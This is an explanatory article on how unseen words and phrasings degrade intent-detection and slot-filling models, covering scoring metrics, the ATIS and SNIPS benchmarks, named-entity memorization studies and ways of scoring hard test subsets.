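# How unseen phrasings and unseen words degrade intent and slot-filling models, and how robustness gains are measured

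## Intent detection, slot filling and two kinds of unfamiliar input

Intent detection and slot filling turn a request in ordinary language into something a voice assistant or chatbot can act on. Intent detection matches the whole utterance to one action from a fixed list. Slot filling labels the words that give the details of the request, such as an artist or a date. *A Survey of Intent Classification and Slot-Filling Datasets for Task-Oriented Dialog* (Larson and Leach, 2022) describes where the two tasks fit in a typical system. Speech recognition turns sound into text, a language-understanding component extracts the intent and slots, and a dialog manager uses them to query a database or operate a device before the system replies. An error in the extracted slots can therefore lead to the wrong action, such as booking a flight to the wrong destination.

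Intent detection and slot-filling models score above 90% on the standard tests, but they score much lower on phrasings and words that were not in their training examples.

### From an utterance to a frame

*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) illustrates the tasks with the request "Play a song by Bob Dylan", whose intent is PlayMusic. For the slots, the model tags every word, usually in the BIO scheme, where B marks the first word of a slot value, I marks each later word of that value, and O marks a word outside any slot.

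| Play | a | song | by | Bob | Dylan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | O | B-artist | I-artist |

The B tag shows where a new value starts when two values of the same type are adjacent. Software then collects the tagged words into a semantic frame, a record of the intent and its slots. Here the frame is PlayMusic with artist = "Bob Dylan". Commercial systems add some further processing. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes assistant software that, given "Set the temperature to 23°C in the living room", returns the intent SetTemperature with a probability of 0.95, the room, and the temperature as the number 23 with the unit Celsius.

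The words that are not slot values, in this case "Play a song by", form the carrier phrase. They are tagged O, but they help show which slot a value belongs to. In Larson and Leach's example, "find me flights going to Orlando from Detroit on Friday", a program with a list of city names would find both cities, but only "going to" and "from" show which one is the destination. A slot-filling model can therefore use both the value and the words around it as evidence, and either may be missing from the training data.

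### How researchers score the two tasks

Intent accuracy is the share of utterances whose intent the model predicts correctly. Slot F1 is calculated over whole slots, and a predicted slot counts as correct only if its label and both its boundaries are correct. Precision is the share of predicted slots that are correct, recall is the share of true slots that the model found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Three invented results illustrate the calculations.

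| Utterance | Correct frame | Predicted frame |
|---|---|---|
| play a song by Bob Dylan on Spotify | PlayMusic; artist: Bob Dylan; service: Spotify | the same |
| add Diamonds to my summer road trip playlist | AddToPlaylist; song: Diamonds; playlist: summer road trip | AddToPlaylist; song: Diamonds; playlist: road trip |
| check the showtimes for Wonder Woman in Paris | SearchScreeningEvent; film: Wonder Woman; city: Paris | SearchCreativeWork; film: Wonder Woman |

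Two of the three intents are right, so intent accuracy is 66.7%. The correct frames contain six slots, the model predicted five, and four of those match exactly. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and slot F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.667 / (0.8 + 0.667), or 72.7%.

The boundary error in the second utterance counts as two errors. "Road trip" is a wrong prediction, which lowers precision, and "summer road trip" is a missed slot, which lowers recall. F1 would have been 90.9% with the right boundary. It would have been 80% if the model had tagged no playlist at all, which is higher than its score for finding two of the three words. The metric therefore penalizes errors on long slot values heavily, since models often find only part of the text.

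Published scores are hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. Weld, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models*, found that most papers count whole slots, pool the counts over all slot types and leave out the O tag. Pooling lets frequent slot types dominate the result. A few papers score each word separately, which would give partial credit for "road trip". Larson and Leach, however, describe O as one of the scored classes, and counting it would raise the score because O is by far the most common tag. Some utterances have two intent labels, and research groups disagree on whether a model must predict both.

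A stricter measure counts an utterance as correct only if the intent and every slot are right. Larson and Leach call this exact match, and Weld and colleagues call it semantic accuracy. In the example, one utterance in three is correct by this measure.

### ATIS and SNIPS

Two English datasets have dominated this research. One is ATIS, the Air Travel Information System corpus, which dates from the early 1990s. Larson and Leach report that in the first round of collection, Texas Instruments employees spoke flight requests to fit a set scenario, while two experts played the part of the system, transcribing each request and translating it into a database query. The version now in use has 4,978 training utterances and 893 test utterances. Weld and colleagues note that about 75% of the data share the same intent, so a program that always predicted that intent would look fairly accurate.

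SNIPS takes its name from the Paris company where Coucke and colleagues worked. The company did not collect its users' requests, so it paid crowd workers to write some. A worker received an intent and the slot values to use, for instance switching on the lights and "bedroom", and wrote a matching request. At least two of three other workers then had to approve its wording, spelling and intent. The benchmark covers seven intents in roughly equal numbers:

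- PlayMusic, AddToPlaylist and GetWeather
- BookRestaurant and RateBook ("Give 6 stars to Of Mice and Men")
- SearchCreativeWork, for finding a book, show or other work
- SearchScreeningEvent, for film showtimes

The common split of SNIPS has 13,784 training and 700 test utterances. Many researchers set aside 700 of the training utterances for tuning, which is why the figure 13,084 also appears. *Adversarial Semantic Decoupling for Recognizing Open-Vocabulary Slots* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2020) lists 39 slot types, while Weld and colleagues give 72 slot labels, probably because the larger figure counts B and I tags separately. Requests are short in both SNIPS and ATIS, averaging 9.02 and 11.4 tokens (roughly words) respectively, according to *A Robust Semantic Frame Parsing Pipeline on a New Complex Twitter Dataset* (Wang and Jin, 2022).

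### Two families of joint model

Early systems handled intent detection and slot filling separately or one after the other. A joint model is one network that learns both tasks together, so it can use each to help predict the other. For example, a playlist slot makes the AddToPlaylist intent likely, and that intent makes a playlist slot likely. A joint model also avoids the weakness of a pipeline, in which a wrong intent at the first step can cause slot errors at the second.

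The first family uses recurrent neural networks, which process an utterance one word at a time. Ray, Shen and Jin (2019) describe the steps in *Iterative Delexicalization for Improved Spoken Language Understanding*. The network looks up each word's vector (a list of numbers) in a fixed word list and combines it with the hidden state, a running summary of the words so far. Many of these networks also run from the last word to the first, so that the hidden state at each word reflects the text on both sides. The network uses that state to compute a probability for every slot tag and outputs the most probable one. Many versions add attention, learned weights that let an output draw on hidden states elsewhere in the utterance. A word outside the list has no vector of its own, so the network treats it as unknown.

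BERT-style models make up the second family. BERT is a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate all the words of a text to one another. It learned general patterns of English from books and Wikipedia before it was trained on intents and slots. It splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces that it has vectors for. Sengupta and colleagues turned it into a joint model by adding two output layers. One predicts the intent from the representation of a special marker at the start of the utterance, and the other predicts slot tags from the representations of the word pieces.

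Weld and colleagues compared published and reproduced results under a common training length, ten passes through the data for ATIS and twenty for SNIPS. Three of their rows, rounded to one decimal, show the change (all figures in %):

| Joint model | ATIS slot F1 | ATIS intent accuracy | ATIS exact match | SNIPS slot F1 | SNIPS intent accuracy | SNIPS exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 2016 | 94.3 | 92.6 | 80.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 | 73.2 |
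| Recurrent with a slot gate, 2018 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 82.2 | 88.8 | 97.0 | 75.5 |
| BERT, 2019 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 87.4 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 92.4 |

The slot gate in the second row passes intent information to the slot predictions. BERT's largest gain is in slot F1 on SNIPS, where it closed about three quarters of the gap to 100%. The best results were higher still when models were not held to a common training length. By 2020 researchers had reported intent accuracy above 99% and slot F1 of about 98% on both datasets, and Weld and colleagues concluded that the two would soon stop being useful as benchmarks.

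There were more specific reasons to think so for ATIS. Weld and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Béchet and Raymond, who estimated that about 2.5% of the utterances had wrong slot tags, which leaves little room for meaningful improvement above 98%. Larson and Leach add that Niu and Penn corrected the annotation errors in 2019 and found that a parser with hand-written rules performed almost as well as the neural networks. Larson and Leach also cite earlier work showing that departure and arrival cities overwhelmingly follow the words "from" and "to". A model that learns this pattern will do very well on ATIS but badly when a user says "I'm in Denver and need to be in Boston by six".

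The test utterances in SNIPS and ATIS come from the same collection efforts as the training utterances, so high scores are good evidence that a model can handle more requests of the kind it trained on, but weak evidence about anything else. Even on familiar requests, models did less well than most of the columns suggest. The exact-match column shows that the BERT model made at least one mistake in about one in eight ATIS requests.

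### New words, new phrasings and open-ended values

Using tweets from American police and fire departments, Wang and Jin separate two difficulties that are mostly hidden in the short requests of SNIPS and ATIS. An out-of-vocabulary (OOV) token is a word in the test data that never occurs in the training data or the model's word list. In one of their tweets, the date "5/12" and the place name "Queens" are OOV tokens if the list lacks them. Adding a single training example that contains "Queens" could mean that it is no longer OOV.

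Such words are rare in SNIPS, but the reported rates vary. Wang and Jin give 2.7%, Ray and colleagues 2.9%, and Yan and colleagues 5.95%. The rates may differ because some papers count every occurrence of a word and others count each distinct word once.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) pattern is a phrasing or stretch of text unlike anything in the training data, even if every word in it is familiar. Wang and Jin's tweet includes a long description of the incident that no other tweet is likely to repeat. An example from requests to an assistant is "should i take my raincoat with me now", which *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches* (Khosla and Gangadharaiah, 2022) lists as a weather query. A model whose weather examples all contain "the weather" or "the forecast" has little basis for recognizing it as one.

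Porjazovski, Moisio and Kurimo (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation in spoken language understanding*, apply "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to any test data that unexpectedly differ from the training data, which would include OOV tokens. Studies also differ in how they mark OOD text. On SNIPS, Wang and Jin mark it by slot type, treating film names and object names as OOD.

An open-vocabulary slot is a slot whose values have no fixed list, length or style, such as a film title or the text of a message. Yan and colleagues count nine in SNIPS, including album, track, playlist and restaurant name. ATIS has almost none, so Yan and colleagues left it out of their experiments, as did Ray and colleagues. Ray and colleagues call these slots "out-of-distribution slots", which can be confusing because a phrase is OOD only in relation to a particular training set, whereas a slot is open-vocabulary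 because of the kind of detail it holds.

Such slots can be difficult to fill even when every word in the value is common. Yan and colleagues give the example "a day no pigs would die deserves a best rating of 6", where the first six words are a book title. A recurrent model tagged only "a day no pigs" as the title, apparently because "would die" looks like the verb of the sentence. Under the scoring rule above, this counts as one wrong slot and one missed slot.

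What these cases share is that the request still has a correct frame, and the system ought to produce it. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift: the inputs change between training and test while the correct label for each input stays the same. If x is the utterance and y its label, Khosla and Gangadharaiah write the condition as

P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x), but P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x).

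In *Distributionally Robust Finetuning BERT for Covariate Drift in Spoken Language Understanding*, Broscheit, Do and Gaspers (2022) prefer the term "drift" and divide drift into changes in what users request and changes in how they request it. In "add song by too poetic to my piano-ballads playlist", an artist missing from the training data would be a change in what is requested. If a user replaced "add ... to" with an unseen wording, the carrier phrase would change, and so would how the request is made.

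Some requests are unfamiliar because the system does not support their intent. Larson and Leach give the example of a user asking a banking assistant, "Did the Tigers win last night?" The words and phrasing are ordinary, but none of the system's frames is correct, so it should decline the request. Khosla and Gangadharaiah call this semantic shift. Much of the literature on "out-of-distribution" requests is about detecting it, and a good score on that task does not show that a model can parse a supported request in new words.

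The two goals can conflict. Khosla and Gangadharaiah trained a BERT-based intent classifier on one dataset and tested it on requests from other datasets that expressed the same intents. In one run, the model misclassified 2 of the 30 unfamiliar requests about dates when it had to choose a supported intent, but 24 when it could also reject a request as unsupported. The unfamiliar wording had lowered the model's confidence below the rejection threshold for many valid requests.

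## Why models mislabel words and phrasings they have not seen

An unfamiliar slot value or carrier phrase removes some of the evidence a slot-filling model uses. The resulting error depends on how the model represents words and which evidence it learned to rely on. Researchers have tested some explanations for these errors by experiment and inferred others from reading through a model's mistakes.

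### One vector for every unknown word

A recurrent model with a fixed word list usually replaces every word outside the list with the same "unknown" symbol, so all such words share one vector. If the list contains neither the singer Tagaq nor the streaming service Deezer, "play Tagaq" and "play Deezer" become identical inputs, and the model has to give both names the same tag. Only context can distinguish the two names, as "on" might in "play Tagaq on Deezer".

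Context sometimes provides too little information to label an unseen word. *Learning to Tag OOV Tokens by Integrating Contextual Representation and Background Knowledge* (He, Yan and Xu, 2020) gives the example "find and add some scat singing to my broadcast". The training data contained "can you append some classical music to my playlist" but not "scat singing". A model that relied on context tagged both words O instead of music type, so it missed the only slot in the request.

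Someone who knows that scat singing is a kind of music would have no trouble here. He and colleagues tried to supply such knowledge from WordNet, a database of relations between words. Adding it raised the slot F1 of a recurrent model on SNIPS from 89.3% to 90.8%, and that of a BERT model from 95.2% to 95.9%. Switching from the recurrent model to BERT made a much bigger difference, especially with little training data. With a tenth of the SNIPS training set, the recurrent model scored 65.9% and BERT 90.0%. But BERT learned about both words and sentence patterns in its earlier training, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from unknown words.

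In *Handling Rare Entities for Neural Sequence Labeling*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network to use context. During training, they randomly replaced slot words with the unknown symbol, so that the network had to rely mostly on the surrounding words, and had it reconstruct the text between slots. The full system reached a slot F1 of 97.2% on SNIPS, against 95.6% when they left the slot words visible. These are overall scores, so some of the gain may come from known words.

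### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

BERT-style models split unfamiliar words into pieces, so very few words are formally out-of-vocabulary. The pieces can still be new to the layers that predict intents and slots. In Sengupta and colleagues' experiments, a case-sensitive version of BERT split "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", and a misspelling of "what" into "wa" and "t". A model trained on ordinary spelling learns which labels go with "would", but it has few examples from which to learn what goes with "LD".

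Misspellings barely affected the intent predictions, since one damaged word rarely changes what the whole request is about, but they affected slot predictions more. On ATIS, the model was prone to mislabel misspelled times of day, such as "nite" for "night". It made fewer errors on misspelled day names such as "suntday", possibly because more of the original word survives. The design of some taggers also makes the problem worse. The BERT model from He and colleagues predicts a word's tag from the vector of its first piece only, so the later pieces can influence the tag only through BERT's attention.

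Sengupta and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of fragmentation by randomly splitting correctly spelled training words. For example, "fly" stayed whole two thirds of the time and otherwise became either "f" and "ly" or "f", "l" and "y". The training data therefore contained many more pieces but no misspellings. The model's slot F1 on misspelled ATIS requests rose from 86.5% to 92.7%, which suggests that unfamiliar pieces had caused much of the loss. On SNIPS, slot F1 rose by only one point on misspelled requests, to 92.2%, and fell from 97.0% to 93.9% on clean requests. Training on artificial misspellings worked better on both datasets.

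Context can help a model label a badly distorted word correctly. *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (2020) gives an example with a simulated speech-recognition error: "I'm leaving from lester and should arrive in Cambridge by thirteen forty five". A BERT model still identified "lester" as the departure point and found the arrival time. Two other models, MILU and CopyNet, missed both. This is only one example, but a phrase like "leaving from" should be enough to identify a place name whatever its spelling.

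### Slot values that read like something else

Models also mislabel familiar words. The main example in Yan and colleagues is "add the song don't drink the water to my playlist", where a recurrent model labeled "water" as an entity name but the reference label was playlist. They argue that the nearby words, "don't drink the water", affected the label more than the wider frame, "add the song ... to my playlist".

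The explanation is plausible, but the example is a poor one. "Don't drink the water" is the title of a song in this request, and Yan and colleagues elsewhere give "look to you", also a song title, the label entity name. The model's supposedly wrong answer may have been right. Another of their examples is clearer:

| Word | Correct tag | Predicted tag |
|---|---|---|
| search | O | O |
| for | O | O |
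| the | B-object name | B-object name |
| sound | I-object name | I-object name |
| of | I-object name | O |
| one | I-object name | B-rating value |
| hand | I-object name | O |
| clipping | I-object name | B-object name |

Numbers are often ratings in SNIPS, and the model labeled "one" as a rating even though the request did not involve ratings. It then failed to join the remaining words into a single title.

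Under exact-match scoring, this request has one missed slot and three wrong ones: "the sound", "one" and "clipping". The score would have been no better if the model had mistagged only "one", because the title would still have been split in two. An error just outside the value lowers the score just as much. When Sengupta and colleagues added punctuation to ATIS requests, their model sometimes tagged the full stop after "Pittsburgh" as part of the city name.

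Long values are more prone to such errors because every word must be tagged correctly. If a model tags each word correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a six-word value right only 0.95⁶ = 73.5% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-word value. Real errors tend to occur together, so the difference is usually smaller, but length still explains some of the difficulty with titles and messages.

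Yan and colleagues base their claim that local words override the rest of the sentence mainly on their reading of errors, but they offer some experimental support. During training, they altered the vectors of words in open-vocabulary slots in the direction that most increased the model's loss (its numerical measure of error), which made those words less useful as evidence. Scores on these slots improved, as expected if the model had been relying on the words too heavily. But adding random noise to the vectors of slot words produced most of the same gain. A conditional random field, an output layer that scores neighboring tags together and leaves the word vectors alone, also produced much of the gain, so part of the original problem was probably inconsistent tagging from one word to the next.

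### Memorized values

A model can learn that a particular name belongs in a particular slot without learning much about the phrases that surround it. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, found an extreme case in dialogue state tracking, where a model keeps a running record of the slots in a conversation. Their dataset has 13 train destinations, but Cambridge is the destination in about half of the cases. When a user mentioned only wanting to travel on Wednesday, the model SimpleTOD recorded the day correctly but also added Cambridge as the destination.

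SimpleTOD generates slot values as text, so it could produce a city that nobody had mentioned, whereas a tagger can only label words that are present. To measure the effect of memorization more generally, Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the test conversations with names absent from the training data. The share of turns in which another text-generating model got every slot right fell from 56% to 27%. In one conversation about "hotel kings cross", it recorded the hotel as "a and b guest house". The measure is strict, because one wrong name makes the whole turn count as wrong, and some of the new names fit their conversations badly (one guest house became a Best Western in Long Beach). But a name that appears nowhere in the conversation is hard to explain except by memorization.

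The best tests of names against context come from named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and labeling them as people, places, organizations and so on. The models are much the same as those for slot filling. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, compared models that used the whole sentence with versions that used only the word or only its context. They trained and tested on two news datasets, CoNLL and MUC-6, and also tested the CoNLL models on Wikipedia. The figures are F1 scores in %, counted word by word:

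| Evidence available | CoNLL | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, word and context | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Simple classifier, word only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| Recurrent model, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

The word alone predicted the label better than the context alone in every comparison, though the difference was small for BERT on MUC-6. The context-only scores for BERT are approximate. Agarwal and colleagues replaced each word with a symbol that was absent from BERT's training for the task, which may have lowered the scores. They also hid only one word at a time, which left the rest of a longer name visible and may have raised the scores.

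Relying on names is often reasonable, because in many sentences the context does not determine the label. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 words that the context-only recurrent model had mislabeled and asked people to label them from the same context, with the word hidden. People chose the correct label in only 47 cases.

Memorizing names also raises a model's score on standard tests, because many names recur. Agarwal and colleagues report that about 65% of the name words in the CoNLL test set also occur in the training set, but Li and colleagues report that 65% of the names in the same test set do *not* occur in training. The figures probably differ because Li and colleagues counted each distinct name once, whereas a few common names account for many of the occurrences.

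In *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested memorization by replacing each name throughout the data with random words, so that every "Putin" became "the united", and retraining a BERT model. The share of names the model found fell from 89% to 76% for names that occurred in training, and from 79% to 47% for names that did not. The model could memorize arbitrary strings fairly well, but it was much worse at recognizing new ones from context.

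They then gave each occurrence of a name a different random string, so the model had nothing useful to memorize. It now found 54% of unseen names, up from 47%, and Lin and colleagues concluded that frequent repetition of names makes a model less likely to learn context. The increase is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two percentages describe different sets of names, and one set may have been easier. Once every string is different, nearly all the test names are unseen, including those that used to be common.

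Their other experiment is closer to open-vocabulary slot filling. They trained BERT to find films, songs, books and television series in Wikipedia sentences with the original titles intact. BERT found 86% of the titles that had occurred in training and 71% of those that had not.

A name may also suggest the wrong label. In *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) collected 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which the context makes the correct label clear but the name suggests another. In one, "Gonzales is a small city in Ascension Parish, Louisiana", models labeled Gonzales as a person. Recurrent taggers trained on CoNLL scored between 28% and 38% on these sentences, and fine-tuned BERT models scored about 75%. All of them scored above 90% on control sentences that used the same names in a more expected way,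 so the names were not difficult in themselves. A larger BERT model did no better, nor did one with four times as much training data.

Ghaddar and colleagues selected sentences that an existing tagger had confidently mislabeled, so their scores do not measure how often names and context conflict in ordinary text. The scores do show that models often follow the name when the two conflict. Adding learned noise to the names during training, much as Yan and colleagues did with slot values, improved the scores by up to 13 points. This improvement makes Yan and colleagues' explanation more credible because the context here was known to be sufficient.

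It is less clear how far these results apply to slot filling. Requests to an assistant are more formulaic than news, and a phrase like "to my ... playlist" greatly narrows down what belongs in the gap. When Broscheit and colleagues tested BERT on requests with either new slot values or new phrasings, the new phrasings generally caused larger drops in performance. A model trained on requests containing "please play" can often label an artist it has never seen, but it has fewer familiar cues when the wording around the artist's name changes.

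### Carrier words tied to one intent

Carrier phrases can mislead a model too. Sengupta and colleagues found that their BERT model had linked individual words in ATIS to intents: "flight" to the flight intent, "fare" to airfare, and "plane" to aircraft. These links work on the standard test, but if a user asks to see "planes" between Boston and Philadelphia, the model may predict the aircraft intent, even though the two cities make it fairly obvious that the user wants a flight.

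Synonyms had almost no effect on intent predictions in SNIPS. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that ATIS is more vulnerable because its wording is less varied. ATIS carrier phrases contain about 430 distinct words, compared with 842 in SNIPS, even though ATIS requests are longer. With so little variety, a single word can be enough to predict an intent during training.

The evidence for this mechanism is fairly good. Changing one word was enough to change the prediction, and retraining results also support it. Adding synonyms to the training data recovered about 70% of the intent accuracy lost to synonyms on ATIS. Splitting training words at random recovered over half of the loss, and adding punctuation recovered more than two fifths, though neither adds synonyms. The problem seems to have been a general dependence on a few fixed wordings, which almost any added variety reduced.

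### Why rare phrasings have little influence on training

The usual training method makes this dependence more likely. It adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the average loss over n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one utterance xᵢ with correct label yᵢ. Every example has equal weight, so a common phrasing has far more influence than a rare one. Suppose 990 of 1,000 requests use "add ... to my playlist" and 10 use "stick ... on my playlist". Reducing the loss on each rare request from 2.0 to 1.0 lowers the average by 0.01, as does reducing the loss on each common request by about 0.01. An adjustment that helps the common phrasing slightly and harms the rare one considerably may therefore still reduce the average.

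A large network can often fit both groups eventually, but with only ten examples it may memorize each one instead of learning that "stick" can mean "add", and then fail on the next variation. A phrasing that is missing from the training data has no effect on training, so the model depends on what it learned from similar phrasings.

*Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) tested how many examples BERT needs to learn a type of name by removing most of the sentences containing that type from the CoNLL dataset. BERT needed at least 25 examples before it began to learn the type, and its performance leveled off at around 100. On JNLPBA, a harder dataset, it needed almost 50 to begin. These figures are for rare labels, and BERT may need fewer examples to learn a rare phrasing of a common label.

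Broscheit and colleagues tested a training objective that averages only the k largest losses in each batch, rather than all of them, so that training concentrates on the examples the model currently gets most wrong. Across 16 setups with unfamiliar phrasings or values in the test data, this was significantly better than averaging every loss in some setups and significantly worse in none. Two more elaborate methods, which gave extra weight to groups of similar requests, performed poorly. Broscheit and colleagues suspect that these methods overfitted because some groups contained only about ten examples.

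They also observed informally that all these methods lost their advantage when requests from the unfamiliar groups made up more than 5% of the training data. That fits the explanation, because ordinary training should be enough once a phrasing is no longer rare.

Collecting more data from users may not make rare phrasings more common. Broscheit and colleagues point out that people whose request fails tend to rephrase it until the assistant responds correctly. New training data then contain even more of the wordings the model already handles.

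## Scoring a model on the hard part of a test set

The simplest way to measure how much a model loses on unfamiliar input is to score the difficult test items separately. Researchers train the model as usual, run it on the whole test set, and calculate slot F1 on only those items (the subset F1). *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (2021) describes the main alternative, which is to test the model on another dataset that shares fewer names with the training data. But another dataset usually also differs in style and labeling rules, and either difference could lower the score. Two parts of one test set usually share the same style and labeling rules.

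The result depends on how researchers pick the difficult items. They can do it by slot type, by utterance or by slot value.

### Three ways to pick the items

Picking by slot type means scoring every slot of a type that tends to be hard, such as film titles. Yan and colleagues chose their nine open-vocabulary types in SNIPS this way, judging each type by the variety and average length of its values. Picking by utterance, as Wang and Jin did, means scoring all the slots in every sentence that contains an unseen word. Picking by slot value, the usual method in named-entity recognition, means scoring only the values that never occur in the training data.

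The five invented requests below show how much these subsets can differ. Suppose the training data contain the slot values "Wonder Woman", "Paris", "Bob Dylan" and "Spotify", along with every word in the requests except "Oppenheimer", "Tagaq" and "queue".

| Test utterance | By slot type: film titles | By utterance: contains an unseen word | By slot value: unseen values |
|---|---|---|---|
| find showtimes for Wonder Woman in Paris | Wonder Woman | none | none |
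| find showtimes for The Long Road in Paris | The Long Road | none | The Long Road |
| find showtimes for Oppenheimer in Paris | Oppenheimer | Oppenheimer, Paris | Oppenheimer |
| play Tagaq on Spotify | none | Tagaq, Spotify | Tagaq |
| queue some Bob Dylan on Spotify | none | Bob Dylan, Spotify | none |

Of the ten slots, only "Oppenheimer" is in all three subsets. The film titles include "Wonder Woman", which the model may have memorized. Four of the six slots selected by utterance also hold familiar values, and "The Long Road" is missing from that subset because each of its words is familiar. But only the utterance method selects the request with an unfamiliar carrier word, "queue".

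All three methods would miss a request like "what can I watch tonight" if the words were familiar and only the phrasing was new. A program can easily list unseen words, but an unseen phrasing is much harder to define, which may be why Wang and Jin used slot types to mark OOD text.

The name of a subset can be misleading. In *Revisit Out-Of-Vocabulary Problem for Slot Filling*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2023) score the same nine SNIPS types as Yan and colleagues, also chosen by variety and length, but call them "out-of-vocabulary slots". In one of their examples, a model mislabels the title "children of divorce" because the training data label those words as an object name, so the words were not out-of-vocabulary. A good score on this subset shows that a model handles titles well, but not necessarily new words.

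### Seen and unseen names

The clearest evidence on unseen values comes from named-entity recognition. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva, 2017) tested three taggers on news, conversations, weblogs and tweets. The share of names absent from training ranged from 35% in one set of news stories to 93% in a small set of tweets. Average F1 was 22 points lower on unseen names for SENNA, a neural tagger, and 29 and 36 points lower for two older statistical taggers. Most of the difference was in recall, so the taggers mainly missed the new names. The paper's conclusion gives an average difference of about 17 points, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

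"Unseen" can mean several things. Tu and Lignos (2021), in *TMR*, count Newcastle as an unseen type if the training data mentions it only as a city and a test sentence mentions "the Newcastle star", where Newcastle is a sports team. They count "John Brown" as having unseen tokens if it never occurs as a labeled name in training, even if "John Henry Brown" does, so a name can have "unseen tokens" without containing any OOV tokens. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (2020) separates partial matches, which share at least one significant word with a training name of the same type, from completely new names.

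Scoring unseen names separately can reveal differences between models that are hard to see in the overall score. Tu and Lignos compared BERT with Flair, a tagger built on a character-level language model. On OntoNotes, a large and varied English dataset, BERT found 89.8% of all names and Flair found 89.4%. Of the unseen names, BERT found 80.0% and Flair 77.6%, a difference about six times as large.

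Tu and Lignos report only recall for these subsets, because precision requires counting false predictions, and it is unclear which subset some of those belong to. If a model labels an ordinary phrase as a person, for example, there is no true name to classify as seen or unseen. Precision can be computed for subsets chosen by utterance or by slot type, because every prediction occurs in an utterance and has a type.

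In *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark of names in classical Sanskrit, every model still recalled seen names far better than unseen ones. The gap was largest for models trained on the benchmark's own data, while Google's Gemini found between 55.6% and 67.2% of the unseen names. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) split GPT-4o's results into seen names, unseen names made of seen words, and unseen names containing unseen words. Using labels to choose the worked examples in the prompt improved results on both seen and unseen names.

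With such models, however, a name missing from the task's training data may still have appeared in the much larger pretraining text. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) looked for signs that large language models had memorized the labels of names during pretraining. The models did much worse without fine-tuning, which the paper takes as evidence against memorization. This evidence is indirect, since a model could have learned a name well and still apply the labeling scheme incorrectly.

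### Drop, gain and error reduction

Researchers can report a subset score in several ways:

- Drop = overall F1 − F1 on the hard subset
- Gain = new F1 − old F1
- Relative gain = (new F1 − old F1) / old F1
- Error reduction = (new F1 − old F1) / (100 − old F1)

Drop and gain are in percentage points. Error reduction is the share of the missing score that a fix recovers.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 slots, 200 of them hard. If a model's F1 is 95% on the 800 easy slots and 70% on the hard ones, its overall F1 is roughly 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. The score on hard slots is 20 points below the overall score, but 25 points below the score on easy slots.

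Comparing hard slots with easy ones is usually more informative than comparing them with the overall score, which already includes the hard slots. Yan and colleagues' recurrent model scored 17.2 points lower on hard, open-vocabulary slots than it did overall on SNIPS, but only 1.7 points lower on a dataset of restaurant requests. They suggest that the second drop is small because about 70% of the restaurant data involve open-vocabulary slots. If so, the model must have scored about 76% on the other restaurant slots, about 5.6 points more than on the open-vocabulary ones. The same comparison on SNIPS gives 22.7 points, so the share of hard slots explains only a small part of the difference between the datasets.

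Suppose fix A improves the model in the example only on the hard slots, and fix B improves it only on the easy ones.

| | Old F1 | New F1 | Gain | Relative gain | Error reduction | New overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A (200 hard slots) | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 14.3% | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| Fix B (800 easy slots) | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 3.2% | 60.0% | 92.4% |

Fix A gains more than three times as many points as fix B, but fix B removes a larger share of the errors. Fix B also raises the overall score slightly more, because there are four times as many easy slots as hard ones. Fix A's ten-point gain raises the overall score by only two points, and would raise it by only 0.2 if 20 of the 1,000 slots were hard. A researcher who looked only at overall F1 could easily miss fix A's improvement.

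The choice of measure can reverse an experiment's conclusion. He et al. reported that adding WordNet to BERT helped most when there was little training data, with a relative gain of 2.89% for 1% of the SNIPS training set and 0.76% for all of it. But the error reduction was smaller with 1% of the training set (6.6%, as F1 rose from 69.5% to 71.5%) than with all of it (14.9%). Similarly, on OOD text, one of Wang and Jin's models gained more points on tweets than on SNIPS (31.8 against 21.7) but had a smaller error reduction (46% against 64%).

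No one measure is best for every purpose. A model that already scores close to 100% can gain only a few points, while error reduction can look large when only a few slots have changed. Readers can work out whichever measure they need from the old and new scores and the number of slots.

Percent signs also cause confusion because some papers use them for percentage points and others for relative gains. Yan and colleagues use them for points. Guo and colleagues report beating Yan and colleagues' method by 0.92% on the hard SNIPS slots, but this is a relative gain. The score rose from 86.09% to 86.88%, or 0.79 points. Li and colleagues report that their model recalled 3.66% more unseen names than an earlier tagger, which is also a relative gain. Their model recalled 2,124 of 2,509 names and the earlier tagger recalled 2,049, so recall rose by 3.0 points and the number of missed names fell by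 16%.

### How the parts add up

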